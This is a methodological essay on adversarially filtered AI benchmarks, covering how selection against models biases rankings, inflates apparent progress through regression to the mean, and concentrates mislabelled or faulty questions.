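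Reviewers were supposed to check that the contributor's answer was plausible, but didn't have to establish that it was right. They could skip even the plausibility check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers estimated three to five minutes per review. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the final questions from those with good ratings.

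Five minutes is very little time to check a question that is supposed to be at the frontier of human knowledge. The process was much better at checking that models disagreed with a contributor than at checking that the contributor was right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give it as their reason for inviting error reports after the release. Experts who later audited the exam disputed many of its answers.

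The organisers also used models in a later filter. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, checked these by hand, and removed any whose answers were easy to find online. Scores stayed about the same after these removals.

### A recent case: the Last Translation Benchmark

Builders still use this method in 2026, against much stronger models. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 hard-to-translate examples covering 109 languages for *Last Translation Benchmark* between May and September 2026. One example is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. The usual Czech word for a nurse implies a woman, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it.

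A contributor enters a text, image, recording or video, along with a correct translation. The platform shows translations by up to ten models. The contributor looks at their errors and writes one or more rules that a good translation has to follow, such as not using the feminine word for the nurses in the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. The contributor can submit the example only if all but two of the ten models break at least one rule and the human translation follows them all. Contributors needed about ten attempts to produce each valid example. One other contributor, fluent in the relevant languages, then checks that an expert could produce a passing translation from the same input and that the models' errors are noticeable and significant.

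Here the contributor writes the scoring rules after seeing the models fail, so the selection affects the scoring as well as the question. A contributor could find a trivial flaw that eight translations share and write a rule against it. How often this happens depends on the reviewer.

A small study by Zouhar and colleagues gives mixed evidence. They asked 22 people to rate translations from a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 77.0. With the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. The raters preferred the human translations from the start, but the gap grew from 4.4 to 22.7 points once they were told what to look for.

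The all-but-two rule also allows the strongest models on the panel to score well. If the same two models had succeeded every time, they could have scored 100% on a benchmark that the other eight always failed. In the main evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.9% of the examples and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 31.9%, although both had been on the panel. The best model from outside the panel, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 19.4%. The evaluation used 911 text examples chosen partly for their difficulty, so scores on the whole collection would probably be higher. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a "stress test" and don't present it as an estimate of typical translation quality, which is appropriate given how the examples were selected.

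### Why scores rise on a second try

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each question in the easier half correctly and a 30% chance for each in the harder half, so it scores about 60%. The benchmark's builder keeps only the questions the model got wrong, about 50 from the easier half and 350 from the harder half, and the model has scored 0% on this new set.

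The same model, unchanged, then takes the 400 questions again. It should get about 45 of the 50 easier questions and 105 of the 350 harder ones right, for a score of 150 out of 400, or 37.5%.

This is an example of regression to the mean. If people select cases because of an extreme result, and the result was partly luck, the luck won't repeat and the next result will usually be less extreme. The builder can reduce the effect by requiring the model to fail several times:

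| Failures required | Questions kept | Kept from the easier half | Expected score on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 5 | 31.2% |
| 3 | 172 | fewer than 1 | 30.2% |

If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the expected score after k failures is

Σ p(1 − p)^k / Σ (1 − p)^k

where both sums run over all the questions in the original pool. The second and third failures remove nearly all the easier questions that the model had missed by bad luck. Further failures hardly help, because the model really does have a 30% chance on each of the harder questions. In every row of the table its score at the time of selection was 0%, and in every row that figure was at least 30 points too low.

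Humanity's Last Exam shows this effect. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were all on the panel used to screen the questions, yet they scored 2.7%, 4.1%, 4.6% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise, since a model's guesses vary from one try to the next. They kept questions that a model might guess correctly on another try instead of filtering more strictly, and say the true floor for these models remains an open question. Two other factors probably contributed. A multiple-choice question could be accepted even if one panel model got it right, and the final evaluation used o3-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o, so some responses may have been marked differently.

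The 8.0% for o1 is therefore a rough guide to how much a score on this exam could rise from zero without the models improving, and it is a small part of the later rise to 48.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the text questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. This doesn't show that R1 is the better model, because the questions were selected from those that o1 failed, and R1 was not on the panel.

The effect disappears if a model always gives the same response and the scoring doesn't change. For example, BERT scored 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI. In the next two rounds, writers faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa, and the RoBERTa models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the questions written against them. Guessing would give 33%, so much of what fooled one copy must have fooled the others too. But a different random starting point was enough to bring the score well above zero.

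Before reporting rapid early progress on a filtered benchmark, researchers should rerun the adversary model on the finished test, preferably several times, and measure progress from that score. In the example above, a new model that scored 45% would be 7.5 points better than the adversary model on these questions. Measuring from the 0% at selection would give a gain of 45 points, six times as large.

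### What the builder has to decide

The four benchmarks differ in nearly every choice a builder has to make.

| Benchmark | What had to fail | Human check | Items that didn't pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | More than a quarter of the simple classifiers that tested the item | Before the filter, by three people | Released as extra training data |
| Adversarial NLI | One model | After the filter, by two or three people | Used as training data, unchecked |
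| Humanity's Last Exam | All four or six models, with some allowance for guessing | After the filter, by one to three reviewers and then the organisers | Left out |
| Last Translation Benchmark | All but two of up to ten models | After the filter, by one reviewer | Left out |

Testing items against several models instead of one makes it less likely that an item gets in because one model happened to fail it, but the rule for combining the results matters as much as the number of models. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of getting an item right. The item would pass a single-model filter 50% of the time. It would pass 5.5% of the time if at least eight of ten models had to fail, and 1.6% of the time if all six models on a panel had to fail. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the true differences are smaller. A strict rule also favors items that no model can ever get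 right, including those with a wrong answer key.

Giving the model more attempts at each question makes the filter stricter, as the repeated failures above show, but giving the writer more attempts makes it looser. If a model misjudges one statement in ten roughly at random, a writer with five tries has a 41% chance of finding a mistake, and a writer with ten has a 65% chance. Humanity's Last Exam gave the models one try per submission and let contributors revise and resubmit, which is close to the worst combination for excluding questions that models failed by chance. Running every accepted question past the panel a few more times before publication would reduce this problem cheaply. For the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues put the average cost of translating and checking at $0.12 per accepted example, including failed attempts, so repetition would have cost very little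 there.

Sakaguchi and colleagues had three people check each of their 77,000 questions before filtering them with AFLite. They kept the 68% for which a majority chose the right answer, the checkers agreed that the options were unambiguous, and simple word association didn't give the answer away. At three cents per check, this cost about $7,000, much of it for questions that AFLite later removed. Checking after the filter costs less because only the surviving questions need it, and it catches faulty questions where they are most concentrated. A builder who can afford only one check should do it after filtering and have the checkers answer the questions without seeing the key. This is easy to arrange for puzzles and sentence pairs. It is expensive for expert questions that take hours, which is why Humanity's Last Exam had a five-minute limit.

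Le Bras and colleagues could show their filter's effect because they still had the full dataset and could draw a random subset of the same size for comparison. WinoGrande's rejected items are also public, but they were released as training data, so they no longer work well as a test for models trained on them. The private questions in Humanity's Last Exam can reveal whether a developer has trained on the public ones, but they can't show the filter's effect because they were filtered too. An unfiltered control set needs items that came from the same writers and went through the same human checks but skipped the filter. The simplest way to get one is to set aside a few hundred random submissions before testing any models on them.

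## Checking whether the choice of model used for selection changes the results

A builder can use an unfiltered control set to measure how much harder the filter made the test, but not to tell whether a different adversary model would have produced a test that ranks models the same way.

### Eighteen adversaries on the same data

The main experiment on this question dates from 2021 and used models that are no longer considered strong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on each filtered set. The models ranged from small relatives of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, a later model. Two of the four datasets, SNLI and MNLI, share a task, though MNLI covers a wider range of text. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, have multiple-choice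 questions about everyday situations.

Phang and colleagues filtered with AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers can predict, but adapted it to evaluation data. Earlier users had filtered a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test items, so future test items helped train the classifiers. Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on training items, then applied the same removal rule to the test items, with no limit on how many could be removed in one pass. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the test items. They trained the scored models separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged the results over several training and filtering runs.

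Filtering lowered all scores, and stronger adversaries generally lowered them more. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, DeBERTa v3 large, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance. On three of the datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that strong adversaries solve the items on which simple shortcuts fail, so the filter removes items that weak models get wrong.

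Strong adversaries scrambled the model rankings on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the adversary. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same base model, the tested model usually fell several places from its rank on the full test. The weakest models were already ranked too low to fall, and no model rose. Bowman, a co-author, calls such patterns "ranking artifacts", meaning that they are predictable but don't come from differences in ability.

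The same paper reports a smaller set of results on questions that people wrote against a live model. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On the first round, written against BERT, about half the models did no better than chance. On the later rounds, written against RoBERTa, most models were at chance, but the largest DeBERTa models were above it and the large RoBERTa model was markedly below it. Results were similar on AdversarialQA, a set of reading comprehension questions each written against one of three models. Every model did worse on questions written against a stronger adversary, and the adversaries' scores seemed to fall slightly more than the other models' scores. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets, so Phang and colleagues didn't draw firm conclusions from these results.

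Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later added a third method, TextFooler, which alters existing examples instead of selecting them. They reported that the rankings could be unstable with this method too.

### Noise or bias

Phang and colleagues offer a benign explanation for the unstable ranking. A strong adversary leaves mostly items that are hard for all the models, so the models guess more and their scores bunch near chance. Suppose 1,000 items survive and the 18 models are spread evenly between 35% and 45%. Adjacent models are then about 0.6 percentage points apart, or six items. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 percentage points, so another sample of equally hard items would reorder much of the ranking. Averaging over training runs doesn't remove this noise, because it comes from the limited number of items.

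The cleanest way to separate noise from bias is to filter the data twice, once with the model itself and once with an equally strong rival. This produces two tests that should be about equally hard. The model should score about the same on both if the problem is only noise, and lower on the test built from its own failures if the filter is biased.

The published results already suggest that both bias and noise were present. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, which is a sign of bias because guessing can't explain it. The falls in rank are also hard to attribute to noise alone, because noise should have raised models in the lower half of the ranking at least as often as it lowered them. A fall is weaker evidence of bias for the strongest models, since they have little or no room to rise. The general reshuffling of ranks on MNLI and SNLI could be mostly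 noise.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) provides the best later evidence, analysing archived results instead of running models again. These include results for 124 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. The harder version of BigCodeBench keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. On a panel of eight, a model's own result matters only when exactly three of the other seven solved the task. The task then stays if the model fails, but is removed if the model succeeds, because four of the eight have solved it. A model's own result on the panel therefore can't raise its score on the finished test, whichever other models are on the panel.

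Li measured this penalty by drawing random panels and replacing one member at a time with an outside model. Voting on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 points on a panel of 96.

Most of the penalty came from the particular answers that counted as votes. When the panel voted on answers to one version of the instructions and Li scored answers to another, members of an eight-model panel lost 1.24 points instead of 4.05. The difference is presumably regression to the mean. The remaining 1.24 points look more like a lasting disadvantage, which extended slightly to other models in the panel members' families. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar outsiders, than when the family had only one model on the panel.

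Li also looked at MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose builders removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. For each pair of models, Li checked whether the one that did better on all of MMLU also did better on the questions MMLU-Pro kept. Li then drew random sets of questions with the same mix of subjects, estimated difficulty and correct answer letters to see how often the models' order would reverse anyway.

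| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Reversed on the kept questions | Reversed on matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two outside models, both scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| A panel model and an outside model | 350 | 28 | 0–4 |
| A model derived from Llama 2 7B and an outside model | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

Among outside models that did clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing, the filter caused no more reversals than the matched sets did. The extra reversals among outside models involved models scoring near chance, much as Phang and colleagues had suspected. But 41% of the comparisons between a Llama 2 7B derivative and an outside model changed direction, which is far too many to be explained by noise. In a broader comparison, 36 reversals remained statistically significant under a strict test, and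 in every one the model that fell behind came from Llama 2.

The panel of models may not be the only cause of this result, because MMLU-Pro's questions were also reviewed after filtering, and the released data don't show which questions each step removed. The matched sets were also slightly easier than the real one.

### Whether this holds for current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with today's leading models, using several of them in turn to filter the same pool. Llama 2 is far weaker than the models people now compare, so we don't know how much current rankings would change with a different adversary. I expect bias against panel members and their close relatives to persist, because it follows largely from how the selection works, but its size could be quite different.

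*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which models spot the anomaly in a text. The test has four versions, each built with a generator from a different model family (GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama). Models did about equally well on versions from their own family and from others. No family scored highest on its own version, but this would happen by chance about a third of the time if each family were equally likely to win. The study covers only part of the question, because generating questions is different from discarding the ones that a model gets right.

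Small changes to a test can greatly affect close comparisons between models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) found that subtle edits to MMLU questions could materially change the relative ranking of models, even though the edits preserved the questions' meaning. Li also describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which models derived from Llama and Qwen were nearly tied on two benchmarks. Sorting the questions by two features that predicted which family would do better produced gaps of six to eleven points in either direction. Selecting questions that an adversary model fails could accidentally cause a similar shift if those questions share such features.

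### Questions on which people disagree

Each test item in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five people, and the answer key is the label that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues used these labels to see what kinds of items survived the filter. For some of their adversaries, the table shows the average annotator agreement on the surviving items, which is the share of the five labels that match the key.

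| Adversary | Kept MNLI items | Kept SNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Annotator agreement on the items that the filter removed in its first pass was about 90% for every adversary. Stronger adversaries left a test with a larger share of items on which annotators had disagreed.

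Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult enough to cause careless mistakes, ambiguous, or mislabelled. Ambiguity probably accounts for a substantial share of them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that disagreement in this kind of task can come from the wording, and that researchers should identify its sources instead of treating one label as correct.

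The models lost more marks than disagreement among annotators can explain. On the MNLI items that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, an annotator picked at random would match the key 73% of the time, while no model scored above 45%. The 73% is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own label helped to decide the key. Still, the models evidently missed many items on which most people agreed. Disagreement is a larger problem when comparing models, because more than a quarter of the individual labels differ from the key, and a two-point lead could easily come from matching the majority on debatable items.

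Using several adversaries wouldn't solve this, since every adversary in the experiment tended to select items with lower human agreement. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for the disputed items and scoring models on how well they predict the full spread of human answers. A benchmark builder who needs a single correct answer could instead drop items on which fewer than four of five people agree, and report how many were dropped.

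### Whether the questions still resemble the ordinary task

People who write questions to fool a model may also write about different things. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised study in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write five questions about each passage and highlight the answers. They randomly assigned the workers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present.

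Participants received $0.75 per passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The 741 participants wrote more than 150,000 questions. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. Because participants were randomly assigned to face a model or not, differences between the groups' questions came from the method rather than the people.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each type. The table gives results for RoBERTa, which they hadn't used as an adversary. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key.

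| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample written against BERT | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP, also built adversarially | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Average of 12 outside datasets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

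Training on adversarial questions raised scores on other adversarial tests and lowered them on most other tests. The average for outside datasets in the last row includes DROP, where adversarial training helped, so it understates the loss on the others. BERT showed the same pattern more strongly, scoring significantly higher on nine of the 12 datasets after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones.

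Comparing the two adversarial columns separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying mattered more, and on the adversarial tests, training on the random sample did help about as much as training on the successful questions. On the outside datasets, however, RoBERTa lost an average of only 1.3 points when trained on the random sample, and another 4.6 when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT. The last column is the relevant one for benchmarks, which normally keep only the questions that fooled the model.

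This is indirect evidence about tests, because a set of very hard questions might be poor training material even if it represented the task well. But the questions had also changed. Of the 1,130 questions of each kind set aside for checking, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 587. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so workers had a financial reason to stop asking them.

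A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles dates. The builder can measure this kind of shift by sorting a sample of ordinary and adversarial questions by type, then report the difference or set a quota for each type. Another remedy, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest, is to have workers edit ordinary questions until the model fails.

### Checks a builder can run

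Suppose a builder has 2,000 checked questions, uses one model to filter them down to 400, and has results from 20 other models on all 2,000. The following checks need little more than those results and some computing time.

1. **Score models that took no part in the selection.** So that readers can tell which models those are, Li recommends publishing the names and families of the panel models, the exact rule for keeping a question, and each panel model's result on every question.
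2. **Compare the order with the unfiltered set.** Twenty models make 190 pairs. The builder counts how many change order between the 2,000 questions and the 400, then does the same for many random sets of 400 with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty. If the filtered set reverses 35 pairs and the random sets reverse between 10 and 20, the filter has done more than make the test smaller and harder. Other models should supply the difficulty estimates, so that the models being compared don't influence them.
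3. **See which models moved.** Reversals among models near chance call for more questions or a weaker filter. Reversals concentrated in one family suggest bias.
4. **Repeat the selection.** The builder filters the original pool with another model of similar strength, and also with the first model again using different random settings. The second repetition shows how much the ranking changes without a change of adversary.

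In the second check, the unfiltered ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because the original pool may contain the shortcuts that the filter was meant to remove. A model that relied on those shortcuts should rank lower after filtering. To decide which ranking is better, the builder needs outside evidence, such as performance on a different test of the same ability.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026) illustrate such a comparison in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 open models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two other common-sense benchmarks, and on a revised version of each. GoldenSwag, the revision of HellaSwag, keeps about 1,500 of the original's roughly 10,000 validation items. Three of the four revisions largely preserved the models' ranking. The exception was WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande.

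They also tested the models on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as tracking a character's false beliefs. The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of them, and the revised versions did no better than the originals. So a benchmark can rank models stably and still be a poor guide to the ability it is meant to measure. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will put models of such different sizes in roughly the right order. A builder who wants to rank leading models should run the checks on models that are close in ability.

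### How adversarial benchmarks age

As models improve, an adversary's influence on the results may fade, but the difficulty it created fades too. In 2019, BERT answered fewer than half of HellaSwag's questions correctly. Results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) imply a score of about 92% for Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model of moderate size. This is close to the human score at launch.

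Some of this progress has little to do with common sense. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening text, the same model still picked the right ending about 70% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. SWAG had failed in the same way. An AI model that annotated the validation set found wildly implausible wording among the wrong endings in 85% of the questions. An early language model wrote those endings, and they fooled BERT, but current models can often reject them without the opening text.

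Adversarial NLI also began to lose its difficulty early, as the results of the largest DeBERTa models in 2021 showed.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied ageing across 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and close to 0 when the gap between them is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, although the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of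 the benchmarks were private.

The exact count of 29 deserves some caution. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. When they used the actual number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same band of the index.

They suggest that adversarial design may help a benchmark last longer. The evidence for this is weak, because adversarial construction wasn't one of the six factors they set out to test. Their main example is Dynabench, which was designed to keep collecting new questions. HellaSwag was also built adversarially, but its questions stayed fixed, and models came to score highly on it.

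A filtered benchmark can also fail to separate models when it is new. Suppose the best model scores 45% on 1,000 filtered questions and the fifth best scores 42%. The index is then 0.94, which counts as very high saturation, even though the models fail most of the questions. If the standard error were calculated from the actual number of questions, the index would be only 0.16. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. A builder who finds this at launch should add questions or loosen the filter, because making the test harder would push the scores closer together.

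## Estimating how many faulty questions survive selection, and why low scores hide them

Filtering against a model discards many of the sound questions in a pool but keeps most of the faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises. A short calculation gives the size of the increase.

### The share of faulty questions after filtering

Suppose a builder starts with 2,000 questions, of which 5% are faulty. The adversary model gets 80% of the sound questions right. On a faulty question, it has a 5% chance of giving the answer the key wrongly marks as correct. The builder keeps every question the model fails.

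Of the 100 faulty questions and 1,900 sound ones, 95 and 380 respectively survive selection. The finished test has 475 questions, and 20% of them are faulty, four times the share in the pool.

In general, let f be the share of faulty questions before filtering, a the adversary's accuracy on sound questions, and m its chance of matching a wrong key. Faulty questions that survive make up f(1 − m) of the pool, and sound ones that survive make up (1 − f)(1 − a). The share of faulty questions after filtering is then

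f′ = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

A better adversary makes the problem worse because it removes more sound questions but hardly any more faulty ones. The last column of the table includes the effect of a human review that catches 70% of the faulty questions and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Faulty questions left | Sound questions left | Share faulty | Share faulty after review |
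|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 950 | 9% | 3% |
| 80% | 95 | 380 | 20% | 8% |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 50% | 25% |
| 99% | 95 | 19 | 83% | 63% |

With the 80% adversary, the reviewed test still has a higher share of faulty questions than the original pool. The reviewers would have to catch 81% of the faulty questions to bring that share back to 5%. With the 95% adversary, they would have to catch 95%.

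Builders rarely know the adversary's accuracy on sound questions, because they can't yet tell which ones are sound. But they do know the share of the pool that survived, s. In terms of s, the formula becomes f′ = f(1 − m)/s, which can't be more than f/s. In the example, 475 of 2,000 questions survived, so at most 21% of the survivors are faulty. The builder can estimate f by having experts check a random sample of the pool before filtering.

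When people write questions against a live model, the selection pool includes every question they tried. Humanity's Last Exam drew more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If one attempt in 20 was faulty, up to 27% of those 13,000 could have been faulty before human review. This estimate is rough because the true share of faulty attempts is unknown, and contributors who kept revising until the models failed may have unintentionally raised it.

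### How the formula compares with measured errors

The best test of this reasoning is in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which checks a slightly different form of the same relation on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. People have relabelled the whole set, so the wrong labels, which make up 11.1% of the total, are largely known.

Guo applied many filters to these images. One filter kept only the images that a single standard classifier got wrong. These were a quarter of the images, and 28% of them had wrong labels. Another kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had wrong labels and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the classifiers could identify, which is what such a filter is supposed to find.

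These results confirm the direction of the effect, but m was much higher than 5%. The typical classifier in the study matched 47% of the wrong labels. With m at 5%, the formula predicts that about 37% of the images left by the single classifier would have wrong labels, but Guo measured 28%.

With a panel, a question survives only if every model fails it, so a becomes the chance that at least one model gets a sound question right, and m the chance that at least one matches a wrong key. Guo's figures imply values of about 98% and 79% for the 66 classifiers. Adding models therefore removes some faulty questions as well as sound ones. If m stayed constant, halving the number of survivors would double the share of wrong labels. In Guo's data, the share rose by a factor of only 1.34 when more classifiers made the filter stricter, and by 1.49 when each classifier had to fail on more views of the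 image.

A model can easily match a wrong key when the wrong answer is plausible or there are few options. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied 114 models on seven benchmarks, several of which involve choosing the better of two responses. On the preference questions their method flagged as mislabelled, one reward model (a model that scores responses) agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the labels in training. More capable models also reproduce systematic label errors from their training data, according to an earlier finding that *BigO(Bench)* (2025) discusses in defence of its own labels.

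A question whose answer is a long number should have an m close to zero, unless the answer key came from a model that makes the same mistakes as the adversary.

Two of Guo's other results show where simple predictions fail:

- **Nearly perfect adversaries.** In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest filters built from the most accurate classifiers left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels. A very clean pool is little protection if the adversary almost never misses a sound item.
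- **Restricted answers.** Guo also imitated the filter behind ImageNet-A, an older set of difficult photographs, which let the classifier choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A curve fitted to the other filters predicted 60% wrong labels, but the true figure was 24%. With fewer options, the classifier was probably more likely to land on the listed label even when that label was wrong.

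Evidence from text and code supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined film-review snippets whose official sentiment labels received a very low probability from a large model. The labels were wrong for 67% of the 136 most surprising snippets and 75% of the 45 most extreme. Using a smaller model to choose the test examples avoided the problem, which is consistent with what the formula implies about strong adversaries.

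Software tasks provide some of the most direct evidence that faults caused the failures. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) audited 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. Zhang and colleagues looked for tests that reject correct fixes, for example because they require a function name that the task never mentions. They found such tests in 74% of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts, and in 20% of those it sometimes solved. With human annotators' labels from a separate study, the figures were 61% and 21%. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the task description, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. SWE-Gym is a training collection, but a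 benchmark builder who kept only the unsolved tasks would have kept the same faults.

Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong fixes. About a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed were wrong. The formula doesn't include these faults, and selecting questions that models fail tends to remove them, because a wrong fix that the tests accept counts as a pass.

A question that every model fails isn't always faulty. Land and Bikel found only 27 questions, out of nearly 21,000, that every generative model got wrong. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and the other five a matter of taste. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found only two with wrong answer keys. The rest were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the model couldn't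 see. Land and Bikel used mostly easy comparisons and more than a hundred models, so all of them were unlikely to fail a sound question. *Beyond Accuracy* used a small set of real exams with harder questions.

### How much a review can undo

The share of faulty questions can change between filtering and release. After filtering, ImageNet-A's builders selected clear pictures of single objects by hand. Guo had one person label 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images this person could decide on, 10% had wrong labels, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. Across all 200 images, the share would be 7% if the other 60 were all labeled correctly and 37% if they were all labeled wrongly.

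A similar result comes from AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pictures to fool a model. For 10.5% of its questions, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer, compared with 19.2% in the ordinary set Guo used for comparison. AdVQA excludes questions that annotators judged invalid, which may explain its lower rate.

Review was much less successful for ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a classifier misclassified under 324 crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo compared about half of the benchmark with the newer ImageNet labels and found that none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of those images.

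Guo's annotator also labelled some images whose correct labels were already known, and caught 10 of 14 wrong labels while rejecting none of the correct ones. That is close to the 70% detection rate in the example above, though 14 labels are far too few to establish a typical rate. Reviewers of expert questions probably do worse. The surviving faults are also likely to be hard to see, so a second review of the same kind would catch less than the first.

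A stronger model can do part of the reviewing. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) aimed to collect school-level competition problems that small open models couldn't solve even in 1,024 attempts. It first kept only problems that one small model had failed 16 times. It then gave two stronger models two attempts each at these problems, and kept a problem only if at least one model reproduced the official answer. After this check and deduplication, 184 problems remained. In the final round, at least one model on the panel failed each of 181 problems in all 1,024 attempts, and all the base models failed 41.

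The check works because a model that solves the problem is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong whole number as a faulty key. Suppose the builder in the first example gives the 475 surviving questions to a stronger model that solves 60% of the sound ones and matches 5% of the wrong keys. About 228 sound questions and five faulty ones would remain, so only 2% would be faulty. However, the test loses every question the stronger model can't solve. A builder who wants questions that defeat the best available models can't use this method, because no stronger model exists to check them.

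### Why low scores conceal faulty questions

Suppose a 300-question test has two versions, one with only sound questions and one in which 42% are faulty, leaving 174 sound ones. Suppose also that a solver who answers correctly gets no credit on the faulty questions.

| Share of sound questions the model solves | Expected correct, no faulty questions | Expected correct, 42% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 3.5 |
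| 90% | 270 | 157 |

For the weak model, chance could easily account for the difference between the clean and faulty versions. It would get three or fewer questions right on the clean version about 15% of the time and six or more right on the faulty version about 14% of the time, and a score of four or five would be unremarkable on either. For the strong model, the difference is 113 questions, far more than chance could produce.

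Even the strong model's score of 157 out of 300 doesn't prove by itself that the test contains faulty questions, because a weaker model that solves 52% of a clean test would get the same score. But people will have other evidence about a model that good, such as its results on similar problems, and they may notice that successive models stop improving at about the same score. With a weak model, they have nothing to compare the score with, and on a new and extremely hard test, a score of 1% is as believable as 2%.

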